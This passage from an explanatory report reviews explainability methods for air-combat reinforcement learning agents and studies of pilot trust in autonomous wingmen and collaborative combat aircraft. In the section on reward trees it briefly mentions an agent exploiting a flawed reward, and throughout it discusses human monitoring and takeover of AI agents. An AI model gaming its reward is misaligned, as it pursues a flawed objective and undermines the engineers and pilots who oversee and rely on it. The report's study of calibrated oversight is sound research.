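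*SHAP* (Shapley additive explanations) avoids this by comparing the output with and without each input. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose two observations affect an agent's probability of breaking away:

| Information the agent has | Probability of breaking away |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Missile warning only | 50% |
| Closing speed only | 20% |
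| Both | 90% |

The missile warning adds 40 percentage points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, an average of 55. Closing speed adds 10 or 40, an average of 25. Together they account for the full rise of 80 points. With $n$ inputs, the rule is to average over every order in which they could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,]$$

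$N$ is the set of all inputs, and $v(S)$ is the output when the network has only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before input $i$.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Li and colleagues' combat agents had 19 inputs, which makes 524,288 combinations for each decision. In practice the software samples only some of them, so the answer is less exact. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) stresses that controllers need explanations that are both accurate and quick, and a pilot has even less time.

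Removing an input is a harder problem, because a neural network has to receive a number for every input. The software usually fills the gap with values from other moments, which can produce impossible situations, such as a missile 2 km away when there is no missile in the sky. The network never trained on such data, so its response may be unrelated to how it behaves in flight. SHAP may also split the credit between related inputs, such as closing speed and change in distance, so that each looks unimportant.

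*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many small changes to the inputs, records the network's output each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation. They are valid only close to the original situation, and whoever applies LIME has to choose how close.

*Explainable Basic-Fighter-Maneuver Decision Support Scheme for Piloting Within-Visual-Range Air Combat*, by Wang, Tu and colleagues, applies SHAP to software that recommends manoeuvres to pilots. Their network learned from a database of engagements to match combat situations to manoeuvres, and they do not describe it as reinforcement learning. They tested whether the recommendations worked in dogfights, but those tests do not show whether the SHAP scores helped anyone.

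### What would have changed the choice?

A *counterfactual explanation* describes the smallest change to the situation that would have led the agent to act differently. If $d$ measures how far apart two states are, the software looks for the state $s'$ that solves

$$\min_{s'} \; d(s, s') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(s') \neq \pi(s)$$

For the uncrewed aircraft that turned away, the answer might be that it would have attacked if the missile had been 5 km farther away. Pilots talk about decisions in much the same way when they review a flight. Anyone can also check the answer by giving the agent the altered situation and seeing what it does.

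The measure $d$ is hard to choose. One kilometre of missile distance, 10 degrees of heading and 500 kg of fuel have no common unit, so the "smallest" change depends on how they are weighted against each other. The search can also find changes that are useless, such as an extra 0.3 degrees on every angle at once, or impossible, such as a fighter at low altitude flying at three times the speed of sound. Saulières notes that counterfactuals are under-represented in explainable RL compared with other methods.

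The word "counterfactual" can also describe a comparison in which the situation stays the same and the action changes. Researchers who trained a simulated fighter jet to decide when to engage explained its decisions this way, comparing the action it took with others it could have taken. This shows what the agent stood to lose by acting differently, but not what change in the situation would have led it to do so.

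### What does the agent do in general?

A pilot who flies with an agent for months needs a sense of its habits more than the reasons for one turn. The simplest aid is a set of short clips. Software can pick them by looking for moments when the choice mattered most, measured by the gap between the best and worst action-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The gap is small on a quiet transit flight, where nearly every action leads to the same result, and large when a missile is ten seconds away. But the clips can only show situations that arose in the recorded flights, so they may make an agent look better than it is if it has never faced its worst situation.

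#### A readable copy

Another approach is to train a decision tree, which a person can read, to imitate the network. Engineers record thousands of situations and the agent's action in each. A program then finds the yes-or-no question that best separates the actions, such as "Is an enemy missile's radar on?", and repeats this within each branch.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Application of self-play reinforcement learning and explainable decision tree*, did this for an agent that fights with radar and missiles. The agent chose one of five manoeuvres, turned its radar on or off, and fired or waited. The readable model used 16 facts about the fight, including the angle to the enemy and whether the agent had locked on to its target. The researchers then had both fight an expert strategy:

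| Fighter | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Readable model | 86% | 5% | 9% |

If each fought 100 times, differences of this size could easily be chance. An air force with such a result might reasonably ask why it needs the network, since it could use the tree instead and have a policy that engineers can read. But this agent chose from a short list of options, and a tree would have much more trouble imitating an agent that moves the stick 50 times a second.

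The result is weaker as an explanation of the network, because two fighters can win equally often by different methods. The relevant measure is *fidelity*, the share of situations in which the tree chooses the same action as the network. If disagreements are independent, a tree with 95% fidelity has less than a 1% chance of matching the network on 100 decisions in a row. After the first disagreement, the two aircraft are in different places, and the tree may meet situations for which it has no examples. Engineers can reduce this problem by letting the tree fly, recording what the network would have done in each situation, and refitting the tree with these examples.

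A larger tree can match a complicated network more closely, but each extra level of questions can double the number of endings. A tree with five levels has up to 32 endings, and one with twelve has up to 4,096. A tree that large is no easier to follow than a script with thousands of rules.

#### Readable from the start

Engineers can also build an agent that people can read directly, without a substitute. Saulières counted 54 works of this kind and 34 that fit a readable substitute to an existing policy. Twenty of the 54 used hierarchies, the largest group, but only 12 of those were designed with interpretability in mind.

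A hierarchy makes only part of an agent's decision readable, as with PHANG-MAN's policy selector. The three-layer agent in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) uses a deep Q-network to choose among named manoeuvres for a simulated F-16. A pilot could see on a display which manoeuvre the network chose, but not why.

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, made the reward readable instead. Expert pilots know good flying when they see it but often can't put it into a formula. The researchers therefore planned to show experts pairs of simulated flights and ask which was better. Their method assumes that an expert prefers flight $j$ to flight $i$ with probability

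$$P(j \succ i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(G_i - G_j)/\beta}}$$

where $G$ is a flight's total reward and $\beta$ sets how often the expert makes mistakes. If the totals are 6 and 4 and $\beta$ is 1, the expert picks the better flight 88% of the time. The method works backwards from the choices to the reward, and stores it as a tree of rules such as "if the other aircraft is out of sight, subtract 3". An agent then trains on that reward.

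Bewley and colleagues tested reward trees on three tasks: following another jet, chasing one that flies erratically, and approaching a runway. Agents trained on the trees did about as well as agents trained on neural-network rewards. No pilots took part, because gathering enough of their preferences would have been costly and complicated. The researchers used formulas to generate the preferences instead. These preferences contained no errors in the main experiments, though the researchers also tested less reliable ones. An engineer can read a reward tree to see what the agent was trained to achieve, which would help them spot a flawed reward before an agent exploits it, but the tree doesn't show how the agent decides what to do next.

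### Software that names an intention

A pilot might want something simpler, such as a label that reads "evading" or "setting up an attack". Chen reported in *Breaking the black box*, a South China Morning Post article, that researchers in Xi'an had created a combat system that could explain its decisions during a battle and share its motives with people. The article called this a breakthrough on a problem that had baffled militaries for years.

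The article is apparently based on a paper from Northwestern Polytechnical University, in the same city, which makes more modest claims. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making method for air combat maneuver based on explainable reinforcement learning*, calculated how important each decision was and how likely each of several intentions was. They used the results to revise the agent's reward and training, then checked the improved agent in simulation. The explanations therefore served the engineers, and the researchers don't describe pilots using them in battle or in a simulator.

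They estimated the intentions with a *dynamic Bayesian network*, a model that updates probabilities as new evidence arrives. Suppose the model starts with a 60% chance that an aircraft is attacking and a 40% chance that it is evading. The aircraft then makes a steep descending turn, which occurs in 20% of attacks and 70% of evasions. The chance that it is evading becomes

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = 0.7$$

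The next manoeuvre updates that figure again. A person watching another aircraft reasons in a similar way, which makes the result easy to understand. But the calculation in this example uses only the aircraft's movements, so it would give the same answer for a script, a human pilot or a network that turned because of a sensor fault. The list of intentions also comes from people. A model with a fixed list would have had to label the odd left turn that one of the Have Remy agents flew with the closest intention on the list.

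Some of the same researchers later studied manned-unmanned teams directly. In *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a method meant to help pilots understand what an uncrewed teammate bases its decisions on. The method first uses a dynamic Bayesian network to find the key decisions in a stretch of flight. Xiong and colleagues describe ten manoeuvres, from climbs to barrel rolls, by changes in speed, direction and height. In a dive, for example, speed rises and height falls while direction stays the same. The method then calculates Shapley values at the key decisions to find which observations mattered.

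Combining the label with Shapley values is sensible because the label tells the pilot what the aircraft seems to be doing, and the Shapley values add evidence from the network about why. Calculating the values only at key moments also saves a lot of computing. The researchers checked the explanations in simulation by removing some of the agent's inputs, but they don't mention a test with pilots, the method's intended users.

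### Explaining a team

Most methods explain one agent at a time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that this is not enough for teams, and offers a display of each agent's recent decisions and the inputs that influenced them. A sequence of decisions is often more informative than a single one. If one aircraft switches on its radar and its wingman turns wide four seconds later, a pilot may recognise a flanking move that neither action would reveal alone. Other researchers have begun to summarise which agents work together and the order in which they carry out their tasks.

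In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods for explaining the decisions of teams of learned agents and adapted several to simulated air combat. They see uses for the results in planning, training military personnel and future operations. They showed that existing methods can produce insights into team combat, but did not test whether those insights help pilots fight better.

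These methods can also miss teamwork. They cannot attribute the decisions of Li and colleagues' agents to the wingman, because the agents receive no information about it. An agent that follows a convention such as "left shoots" poses a similar problem. SHAP could correctly identify "on the left" as the input that mattered, but a pilot would still not understand why it mattered, because the rest of the explanation lies in the agent's training history.

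Decision trees may help here as well. At the 2026 AAAI conference, partners in a European project on collaborative air combat presented a way to extract them from neural networks that plan paths for several agents, according to EASN's *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization*. Finding paths that don't conflict is a much narrower task than fighting as a team, though.

### Plausible but wrong

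Suppose the pilot's display shows "avoiding missile" when the uncrewed aircraft turns away. There is a missile 18 km away, and the agent usually turns away from missiles at that distance. This time, however, it turned because a faulty filter put the opponent at an absurd range, as happened with the small interceptor drone. The label is wrong, but it fits everything the pilot can check, so the pilot lets the aircraft go.

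A decision tree that imitates a network can score well on average and still fail in the strange situations where a pilot would most want an explanation. Suppose the tree copies the network's choice in all of 950 ordinary situations and in none of 50 strange ones. Its fidelity, the share of choices it copies, is still 95%.

#### Testing an explanation

The most common way to check an explanation is to remove the inputs it rates as important and see whether the agent's decision changes. Suppose SHAP rates three inputs as the most important for each of 1,000 turns. Engineers replace those three with typical values, and the decision changes in 700 cases. When they replace three inputs at random, it changes in 150. This shows that the high-scoring inputs do affect the decision. If both figures were 150, the scores would be no better than random selection, however sensible they looked to a pilot.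 The test shares a weakness with SHAP, since the replacement values may together describe an impossible situation.

The test by Xiong and colleagues is of this general kind, and is the closest to a faithfulness check in these air combat studies. Such a test shows more about an agent if engineers don't retrain it. If removing an input from a trained network changes its choices, the network was using that input. Training a new agent that fights just as well without the input shows only that an agent can manage without it, and the original may still have relied on it completely.

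Engineers can also replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the method still highlights the missile, its output reflects the data or the network's structure rather than anything the agent learned.

A stronger test uses an agent whose reasons are known in advance. Bewley and colleagues could run such a test for rewards because they had written the formulas that stood in for their experts, so they could compare each tree with the correct formula. In the chasing task, the formula rewarded a set distance, a clear line of sight and level wings, with a large penalty for flying too low. An equivalent test for combat would be to train an agent with a deliberate fault, such as ignoring missiles from the left, and see whether someone who hasn't been told about the fault can find it from the explanations.

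Explanations should also help people predict what the agent will do. If the missile's direction caused a turn to the right, moving the missile to the other side should produce a turn to the left. A pilot could test this in a simulator without knowing anything about neural networks, and a wrong prediction would be a reason to doubt either the explanation or the agent.

#### Faithful but mistaken

An explanation can pass all these tests and still mislead, because the agent itself may be wrong. In the example of the hard turn, the agent may have turned because it estimated a value of +1.5 for a shot, but a shot may not follow. Engineers can check the estimate by running 1,000 simulated fights from the same position and averaging the shot reward the agent collects. If the average is 0.1, the estimate was far too high, even though the explanation was faithful. That finding is useful to an engineer,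 but a pilot who had read "good chance of a shot" on a display would have been misled.

This is one reason to expect explanations to prove useful on the ground first. After a simulated fight, an engineer or instructor can compare several methods, replay the moment with one input changed, and discard an explanation that fails. The training use that Selmonaj and colleagues propose allows time for this. A pilot in the air would have only a few seconds and one label, with no way to test it. Air traffic controllers have worked with a learned agent's explanations in a study, but no pilot appears to have used explanations in any of the air combat work described here.

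## How is a pilot's trust in an agent measured, and what changes it?

A pilot who sees no explanation, or has no time to read one, must still choose whether to leave the agent in control or step in. Researchers try to measure how much pilots trust the agent when they make that choice. But a trust score alone cannot show whether the choice was right, because that depends on how reliable the agent is and what is at stake.

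### When is it right to rely on the agent?

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is about to attack. Success would be worth $B$ and failure would cost $C$. If the pilot calls the aircraft back, the team gains and loses nothing. With a chance of success $p$, letting the aircraft attack is worth $pB - (1-p)C$ on average, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If $B$ is 10 and $C$ is 30, the pilot should leave the agent in control only when its chance of success is above 30/40, or 75%. The agent in an earlier example succeeded in 95% of its intercepts with a clean radar picture and 60% under jamming:

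| Situation | Average result of letting it attack | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clean radar | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = +8 | Leave it in control |
| Jamming | 0.60 × 10 − 0.40 × 30 = −6 | Call it back |

A pilot who thinks the agent succeeds 80% of the time, with or without jamming, will always let it attack. Under jamming this is over-reliance, and the team loses an average of 6 points per attack. A pilot who thinks the agent succeeds 70% of the time will always call the aircraft back. With a clean radar picture this is under-reliance, and the team forgoes 8 points per attack. The first pilot also underestimates the agent when the radar is clean, but this does no harm because the estimate of 80% and the actual rate of 95% are both above the threshold for letting it attack.

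The threshold rises with the harm a mistake would do. If the aircraft is cheap and $C$ is only 10, the threshold falls to 50% and attacking under jamming becomes the better choice. If a mistake could destroy an airliner and $C$ is 990, the threshold is 99% and the pilot should call the aircraft back even with a clean radar picture. A pilot can therefore trust the agent equally in all these cases and still be right to let it attack in some and call it back in others.

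In an aircraft like the X-62A, the pilot can let the agent fight or take the controls and fight. Both options risk the same loss, so the size of that loss doesn't affect the choice, and the better fighter should fly. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, uses this comparison to define over-trust and under-trust. Pilots over-trust an agent if they think it is better than they are when it is worse, and under-trust it if they think it is worse when it is better. Applying the definition requires an honest estimate of the pilot's own chances, which are lower if the pilot has been busy with another task and has lost track of the fight.

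### What pilots say, do and feel

Researchers measure trust in three ways, and each can pick up something else:

| Measure | Examples | What it can mistake for trust |
|---|---|---|
| What pilots say | Ratings during or after a flight | A general liking for technology, or a reaction to how the flight ended |
| What pilots do | Switching the agent off, following its advice, looking up to check on it | Orders, habit or a lack of time |
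| What their bodies show | Heart rate, sweating | Stress, effort or the force of a hard turn |

How much pilots say they trust automation may not predict how much they use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, asked 17 active-duty military aviators to handle four computer tasks at once, any of which they could hand to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Those with a more trusting attitude to technology also reported more trust in this automation, but neither rating predicted how much they used it. Aviators under a heavier workload were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on, so a pilot who uses automation because of overload could be mistaken for one who trusts it.

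Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap". They had only 17 participants, so they could have missed a weak link between trust and use, and nobody was in danger if the automation failed. Still, their results are a good reason not to rely on questionnaires to predict what pilots will do.

Pilots' actions are harder to fake than their statements about trust, but they can be just as ambiguous. Javorsek, the former manager of DARPA's ACE programme, wanted to measure trust by how long pilots leave an agent in control before switching it off. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) compares this measure with the miles per disengagement that self-driving car developers report.

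Counting flight hours per disengagement favors complacent pilots unless someone also checks whether each takeover was needed. If two pilots each fly ten hours with an agent that makes four serious errors, a pilot who catches every error and takes over scores 2.5 hours per disengagement, while one who notices none of them has a perfect record. The same problem affects the X-62A dogfights of 2023, for which Edwards Air Force Base reported no disengagements. That is good evidence that no emergency arose, but the pilots may have been watching very closely because they did not trust the agent.

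Air forces also have far fewer hours to count than car companies. Javorsek cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles to prove it is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. By the rule for clean test records, that many miles without a failure would show a failure rate below about one in 92 million miles. In 2022, he counted one aircraft, the X-62A, and "very few" flight hours for air combat. He proposed turning whole squadrons of crewed aircraft into test aircraft to collect thousands of hours. DARPA now has a small version of this in the VENOM F-16s. Their switch between human and AI control is meant for experiments with a human on the loop. If each of the six jets flew 200 hours a year under AI control, together they would collect 1,200.

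Physical measures can be taken continuously, without stopping the pilot to ask a question. But Ranes and colleagues left them out because they track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. This is a bigger problem in a dogfight, where a pilot's heart may race in a hard turn whoever is flying. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, examined how workload depends on the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the pilot's other tasks. Without information of this kind, researchers could mistake a dangerous moment in the fight for a loss of trust.

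### Trust trials in flight

The goal of ACE was for pilots to manage a battle while an agent flew their own aircraft, so its researchers studied how pilots divided their attention. Test pilots sat in the back of an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer at the University of Iowa, and did a battle management task during mock combat. Sensors recorded where they looked and how their bodies responded. The more often pilots looked outside to check on the flying, the less they seemed to trust the agent.

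Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* (2021) explains that a safety pilot in the front seat carried out control inputs generated by an AI, so the AI appeared to be flying although it was not connected to the controls. This let researchers study trust in real flight before any agent was ready to fly a jet. However, a pilot who knows that a safety pilot has a hand on the stick has less to fear from the agent, and trust is hard to study without some risk.

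In a related experiment, published in 2022 and funded by the Air Force Test Pilot School, nine pilots took part in live dogfights made up of nine short scenarios. They also performed a mission management task while monitoring what the researchers called an autonomous agent. The researchers recorded eye movements, mental workload and task performance. Disengagements, checks on the agent and workload looked promising as real-time signs of trust when compared with the pilots' own ratings. The reported results do not show that the agent was trained by reinforcement learning.

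The researchers could not yet tell whether a given level of trust was too high, too low or about right. Comparing the number of takeovers with the number of failures would not be enough, because pilots could take over at the wrong moments. Suppose an agent would have failed at 15 of 100 moments, and pilots took over at 12 of the 100. If only seven of those takeovers came when the agent would have failed, the pilots missed eight failures and took over five times unnecessarily. To find out when the agent would have failed, engineers would have to replay each moment in a simulator and let the agent continue.

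Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, then tested a system for changing where pilots look, which helped them divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. In live combat manoeuvres, pilots who had the aid did better on their tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload. Again, the agents' control was only simulated. The better task performance is encouraging, but more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it, because an aid that made pilots comfortable with a bad agent would also raise trust.

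ACE also moved its trust research closer to the agents. In January 2023, the Test Pilot School held what DARPA called a Trust Capstone, which used simulators to examine how well pilots and agents were aligned. DARPA gave no trust scores when it announced the event. It planned to follow the capstone with trust flights in the X-62A later that year. In *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*, Kohler reports that the L-29s came to Edwards Air Force Base in 2024 for Have Fortitude, another trust project supporting ACE.

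### Good and bad advice from four drones

A pilot who directs several CCAs has to trust the information they send as well as their flying. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) describes a study of this by CAE, a company that makes flight simulators. The 28 participants, half of them military pilots and half with almost no flying experience, each used an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four simulated CCAs.

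Each participant flew four missions to attack enemy air defences. Every mission had five radar contacts, which could be real targets or decoys. The CCAs' sensors produced a confidence score for each contact, and under the rules, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could also open the data from each drone and check the combined score themselves. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right.

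The study did not use a learned agent. The CCAs followed scripted behaviour graphs, and the experimenters decided which recommendations would be correct. This gave them good control over accuracy, but the study shows how people react to planned errors, not to the strange errors of a neural network.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet as often as they liked, and the rating box blinked if they had not used it for 45 seconds. Average trust was 3.82 in missions where the recommendations were good throughout or started well, and 2.37 where they were bad throughout or started badly. The trust score gave extra weight to ratings made soon after a report, when participants had just found out whether the recommendations were right.

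Early recommendations seemed to affect trust more than later ones. Trust in the mission with three good recommendations followed by two bad ones was not significantly different from trust in the mission where all five were good, and two good recommendations at the end of a mission did not make up for three bad ones at the start. But the mission that started well also had more good recommendations in total (three instead of two), so order and quantity changed together. A fairer test would vary the order and keep the number of good recommendations the same.

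The paper also describes two of its missions inconsistently. Its overview of the design lists the third mission as bad throughout and the fourth as starting with two good recommendations, while the results treat the third as starting well and the fourth as bad throughout. The version in the results fits the participants' behaviour much better, but the finding about first impressions depends on that version being correct.

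The continuous trust score did not significantly predict how well participants identified targets or how often they followed recommendations. Trust ratings from a questionnaire after each mission correlated with both, at 0.41 and 0.48. But by then participants knew how the mission had gone, and good advice would have raised both their trust and their accuracy, so the correlations do not show that greater trust in the CCAs improved performance. Scielzo and Lin nevertheless write in their discussion that both trust measures were related to performance.

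The heart data are weaker still. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands, and because of procedural mistakes, only the pilots' data were usable. Heart rate differed around the moments when pilots learned whether they had been right, but only slightly, by less than a tenth of the normal spread. CAE funded the study, and the researchers recommend their own continuous score for future research. The results may still be right, but an independent group should repeat the study before anyone builds a cockpit display around the score.

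### Does one bad drone spoil the rest?

When a pilot directs several drones, one faulty aircraft could reduce trust in all of them. Laboratory studies had found this effect with other kinds of automation. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested for it with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes six scenarios in which pilots watched four collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) for errors, reported anything odd and chose one aircraft to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable drone.

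The pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly. They seem to have judged each aircraft separately, as calibrated trust requires. This result is more encouraging for mixed teams than the laboratory results were, but 13 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and Lyons said the result needed to be repeated.

Pilots also may not always be right to judge CCAs separately. When one drone errs because its sensor is damaged, the pilot learns little about the others, but if all four carry the same trained network, a bad decision by one suggests that the others could make the same mistake in the same situation. The right response depends on why the drone failed, which the pilot may not know.

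The unreliable drone also added to the pilots' workload, and pilots reported less workload with drones they trusted more. They may have spent less effort checking the drones they trusted, or the reliable drones may have been both easier to manage and easier to trust.

### What were the participants trusting?

| Study | Participants | What they dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Test Pilot School dogfights, 2022 | 9 pilots | An "autonomous agent", not known to be learned |
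| Smith and Schnell | Pilots in live flight | Agents simulated to be in control |
| ACE Trust Capstone, 2023 | Pilots in simulators | Agents of unspecified type; no published trust scores |
| Scielzo and Lin | 14 pilots, 14 novices | Scripted CCAs with planned errors |
| Lyons and colleagues | 13 fighter pilots | Simulated CCAs with planned errors |
| Ranes and colleagues | 17 aviators | Task automation with preset reliability |

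None of the published trust results clearly comes from people working with a learned agent. The results probably carry over in part, since people should lose trust in any teammate that gives bad advice. It is less clear whether they would notice a learned agent's errors. An attentive person can usually spot an error planned for a study, but a learned agent may fly well in almost every situation and fail in one that looks ordinary from the cockpit.

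### Showing pilots how the fight is going

Taylor's team at SoarTech, a software company, tried to adjust trust directly by putting signals in a pilot's helmet display. They built a virtual-reality dogfight in which autonomy nominally flew the aircraft and the pilot could take over. One symbol showed whether the autonomy classed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. A number gave its estimated chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, and another symbol warned of upcoming hard turns.

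Pilots found the first symbol useful, and some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The warning of hard turns was not fully working when they evaluated the display. The chance of winning was the most difficult to produce. A displayed chance of 75% is accurate if the agent wins about 75 of every 100 fights in which it appears, and the team would need many fights to check this. An agent that is overconfident in unfamiliar situations would give its most misleading estimates when the pilot most needed accurate ones, so Taylor suggests combining the agent's estimate with one from separate software.

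The software also changed its assessment several times a second, so the team had to slow the display to a speed people could follow. Taylor adds that a system for calibrating trust must sometimes tell the pilot to trust the agent less. A company might be reluctant to include that feature in a product it wants to sell.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

F-16 pilots have worked with one kind of emergency autonomy, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), since the Air Force introduced it across the fleet in September 2014. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a study from 2012 to 2014 that tracked the system's introduction among test pilots, engineers, managers and operational pilots.

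Test pilots' trust depended heavily on how the system behaved. They wanted it to intervene only when a crash was imminent, and to recover the aircraft much as a pilot would. Training flights that demonstrated its reliability also increased their trust. In a later survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, those who considered the system more useful were much more likely to use it, although using it may also have convinced them that it was useful.

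A system's reputation also affects pilots' trust in it. In the first year of a longer study, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots about how their opinions of the system had changed, how well they understood it and what stories they had heard about it. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, tells one such story, about a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up.

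Pilots may not accept learned wingmen in the same way, because the stakes in the two cases are very different. Suppose saving a pilot and an F-16 matters 1,000 times as much as avoiding an unnecessary pull-up. Under the reliance rule, the pilot should let the system act even if there is only about a 0.1% chance that the pull-up is needed. In the earlier attack example, the agent's chance of success had to be above 75%.

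Pilots also get clearer evidence from Auto-GCAS than from an air combat agent. After a recovery, the flight data show how close the aircraft came to the ground and whether the pilot had begun to pull up. But when an uncrewed aircraft turns away from an opponent, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had attacked. The agent may also survive many poor decisions through luck, or lose after a good one.

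Finally, Auto-GCAS does one job and has no opponent, so pilots can learn what its recovery looks like and expect roughly the same thing next time. A learned agent chooses among many manoeuvres against opponents who are looking for its weaknesses. The record of Auto-GCAS is therefore strong evidence that fighter pilots will hand over control to a machine that has proved reliable, but only weak evidence about how long a tactical agent would need to prove reliable.

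### Training with the aircraft

Air Force officials expect trust in CCAs to come mostly from practice. Cantwell (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, reports that officers at an Air Force symposium spoke of "sets and reps", in which pilots repeatedly see the autonomy do its job in different scenarios. Pilots at first wanted as much information and detailed control as possible. As they gained confidence, especially in virtual environments, they asked for less.

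This would ease the workload problem, but asking for less information could indicate either calibrated trust or complacency. Trainers could tell the two apart by planting faults. If experienced pilots want less data but still notice when a drone drifts out of its assigned airspace, their confidence is probably justified. If they stop noticing, they have learned to rely on the drones working correctly in the simulator.

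The officers also pointed out that other crews have to trust a CCA, as well as the pilot giving it orders. In a large strike force, every crew nearby depends on the drone to keep its distance and stay at its assigned altitude. Most of those crews will have had much less practice with it than that pilot, and they cannot call it back.

Software updates can make both test results and a pilot's practice out of date. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's experimental CCA unit, wants operators to fly, criticise the software and have an improved version the next day. Pilots would need to know which behaviours had changed, and perhaps practise with those again before relying on them.

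Frank Kendall, the former Air Force Secretary who flew in the X-62A, argued in July 2026 that trust takes practice. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said, according to Defense News' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026). He favours combat simulators with realistic cockpits because they allow many more trials than real aircraft do. He said pilots with CCAs were soundly beating those without them in these simulations and losing no crewed fighters.

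Kendall's account is a good argument for having CCAs but is less informative about trust. The simulated drones are only as reliable as their designers make them. If the simulated drones succeed 95% of the time and the real ones 70%, pilots will arrive at their first exercise trusting the real drones too much, however many hours they have practised.

Exercises with real aircraft can correct this. Kendall looks forward to seeing CCAs in Red Flag, the Air Force's main large-scale air combat exercise, but he worries that the Air Force will treat early setbacks as an excuse to "retreat". Scielzo and Lin's results give that worry some support, since their participants' trust hardly recovered within a mission after a bad start.

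A few early failures would be poor evidence of whether a CCA is good enough. If it succeeded in seven of its first ten attacks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so commanders who need 75% could not tell whether it met their requirement. The causes of the three failures would be more useful than the count. If a datalink was lost and engineers can fix it, that is a reason to keep flying, but even one attack on the wrong aircraft could be a reason to stop.

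## Does combat need explanations, or only a record of reliability?

Suppose an agent has won 95 of 100 test engagements, but nobody can explain how it chooses its manoeuvres. One view is that an air force can send it into combat anyway, as it would a well-tested missile. The opposing view is that people also need to know the agent's reasons, because the next fight may not resemble the tests.

### The argument for explanations

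The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody should rely on an agent in combat without a justification.
2. A justification requires grounds for expecting the agent to succeed in the situation at hand.
3. War brings situations that no test record covers.
4. In those situations the grounds must come from the agent's reasons, so people need some access to them.

Hardly anyone would dispute step 1, but it leaves open who must have the justification. A pilot who fires a missile has probably not read its test reports and relies on the people who have. Similarly, engineers could study an agent's reasons without displaying them in the cockpit. Relying on a poor agent can also be right if the alternative is worse. If a missile is five seconds away and the pilot cannot react in time, an agent with a 40% chance of evading it should fly the aircraft.

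In step 2, "the situation at hand" has to mean a kind of situation, since every fight is new in some detail. The more narrowly that kind is defined, the fewer tests fall within it. Suppose an agent succeeded in 183 of 200 test attacks, or 91.5%. It succeeded in 171 of 180 attacks with a clean radar picture and 12 of 20 under jamming. A pilot who faces jamming should go by the jamming results, but with only 20 attacks, the true success rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

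Step 3 is true, and an enemy will look for the gaps. But software can cover some of them without an explanation. A run-time monitor keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground, regardless of why the agent dives. Other software could compare the agent's observations with its training data and warn the pilot when the two differ too much.

Step 4 is the weakest step, because the pilot can call the agent back when neither its record nor anything else gives grounds for relying on it. Explanations are also least dependable in unfamiliar situations, because nobody has tested the explanation method there either. A pilot who knows the agent's reason still has to judge whether it is a good one.

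An explanation can still show which part of the record applies. Suppose the agent turned away from missiles in 200 tests and survived 190 of them. Over an unfamiliar coastline, it turns away again. Those 200 tests are relevant if a faithful explanation attributes the turn to a missile, but not if it attributes the turn to a radar reflection from a ship. The turn looks the same in both cases, so the record alone cannot show whether the tests apply. Explanations can therefore strengthen a justification, but this does not mean that every justification needs an explanation.

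### The case for relying on the record

An agent that works the controls as often as PHANG-MAN makes 150 decisions in the three seconds a pilot might take to read one explanation, so the pilot could at best follow explanations of whole manoeuvres.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, adds that opacity matters less in dogfights between jets, because the agent is unlikely to attack the wrong target. That is reasonable when both sides can see each other, but at 70 km the target appears as a radar return, and misidentifying it is one of the main dangers.

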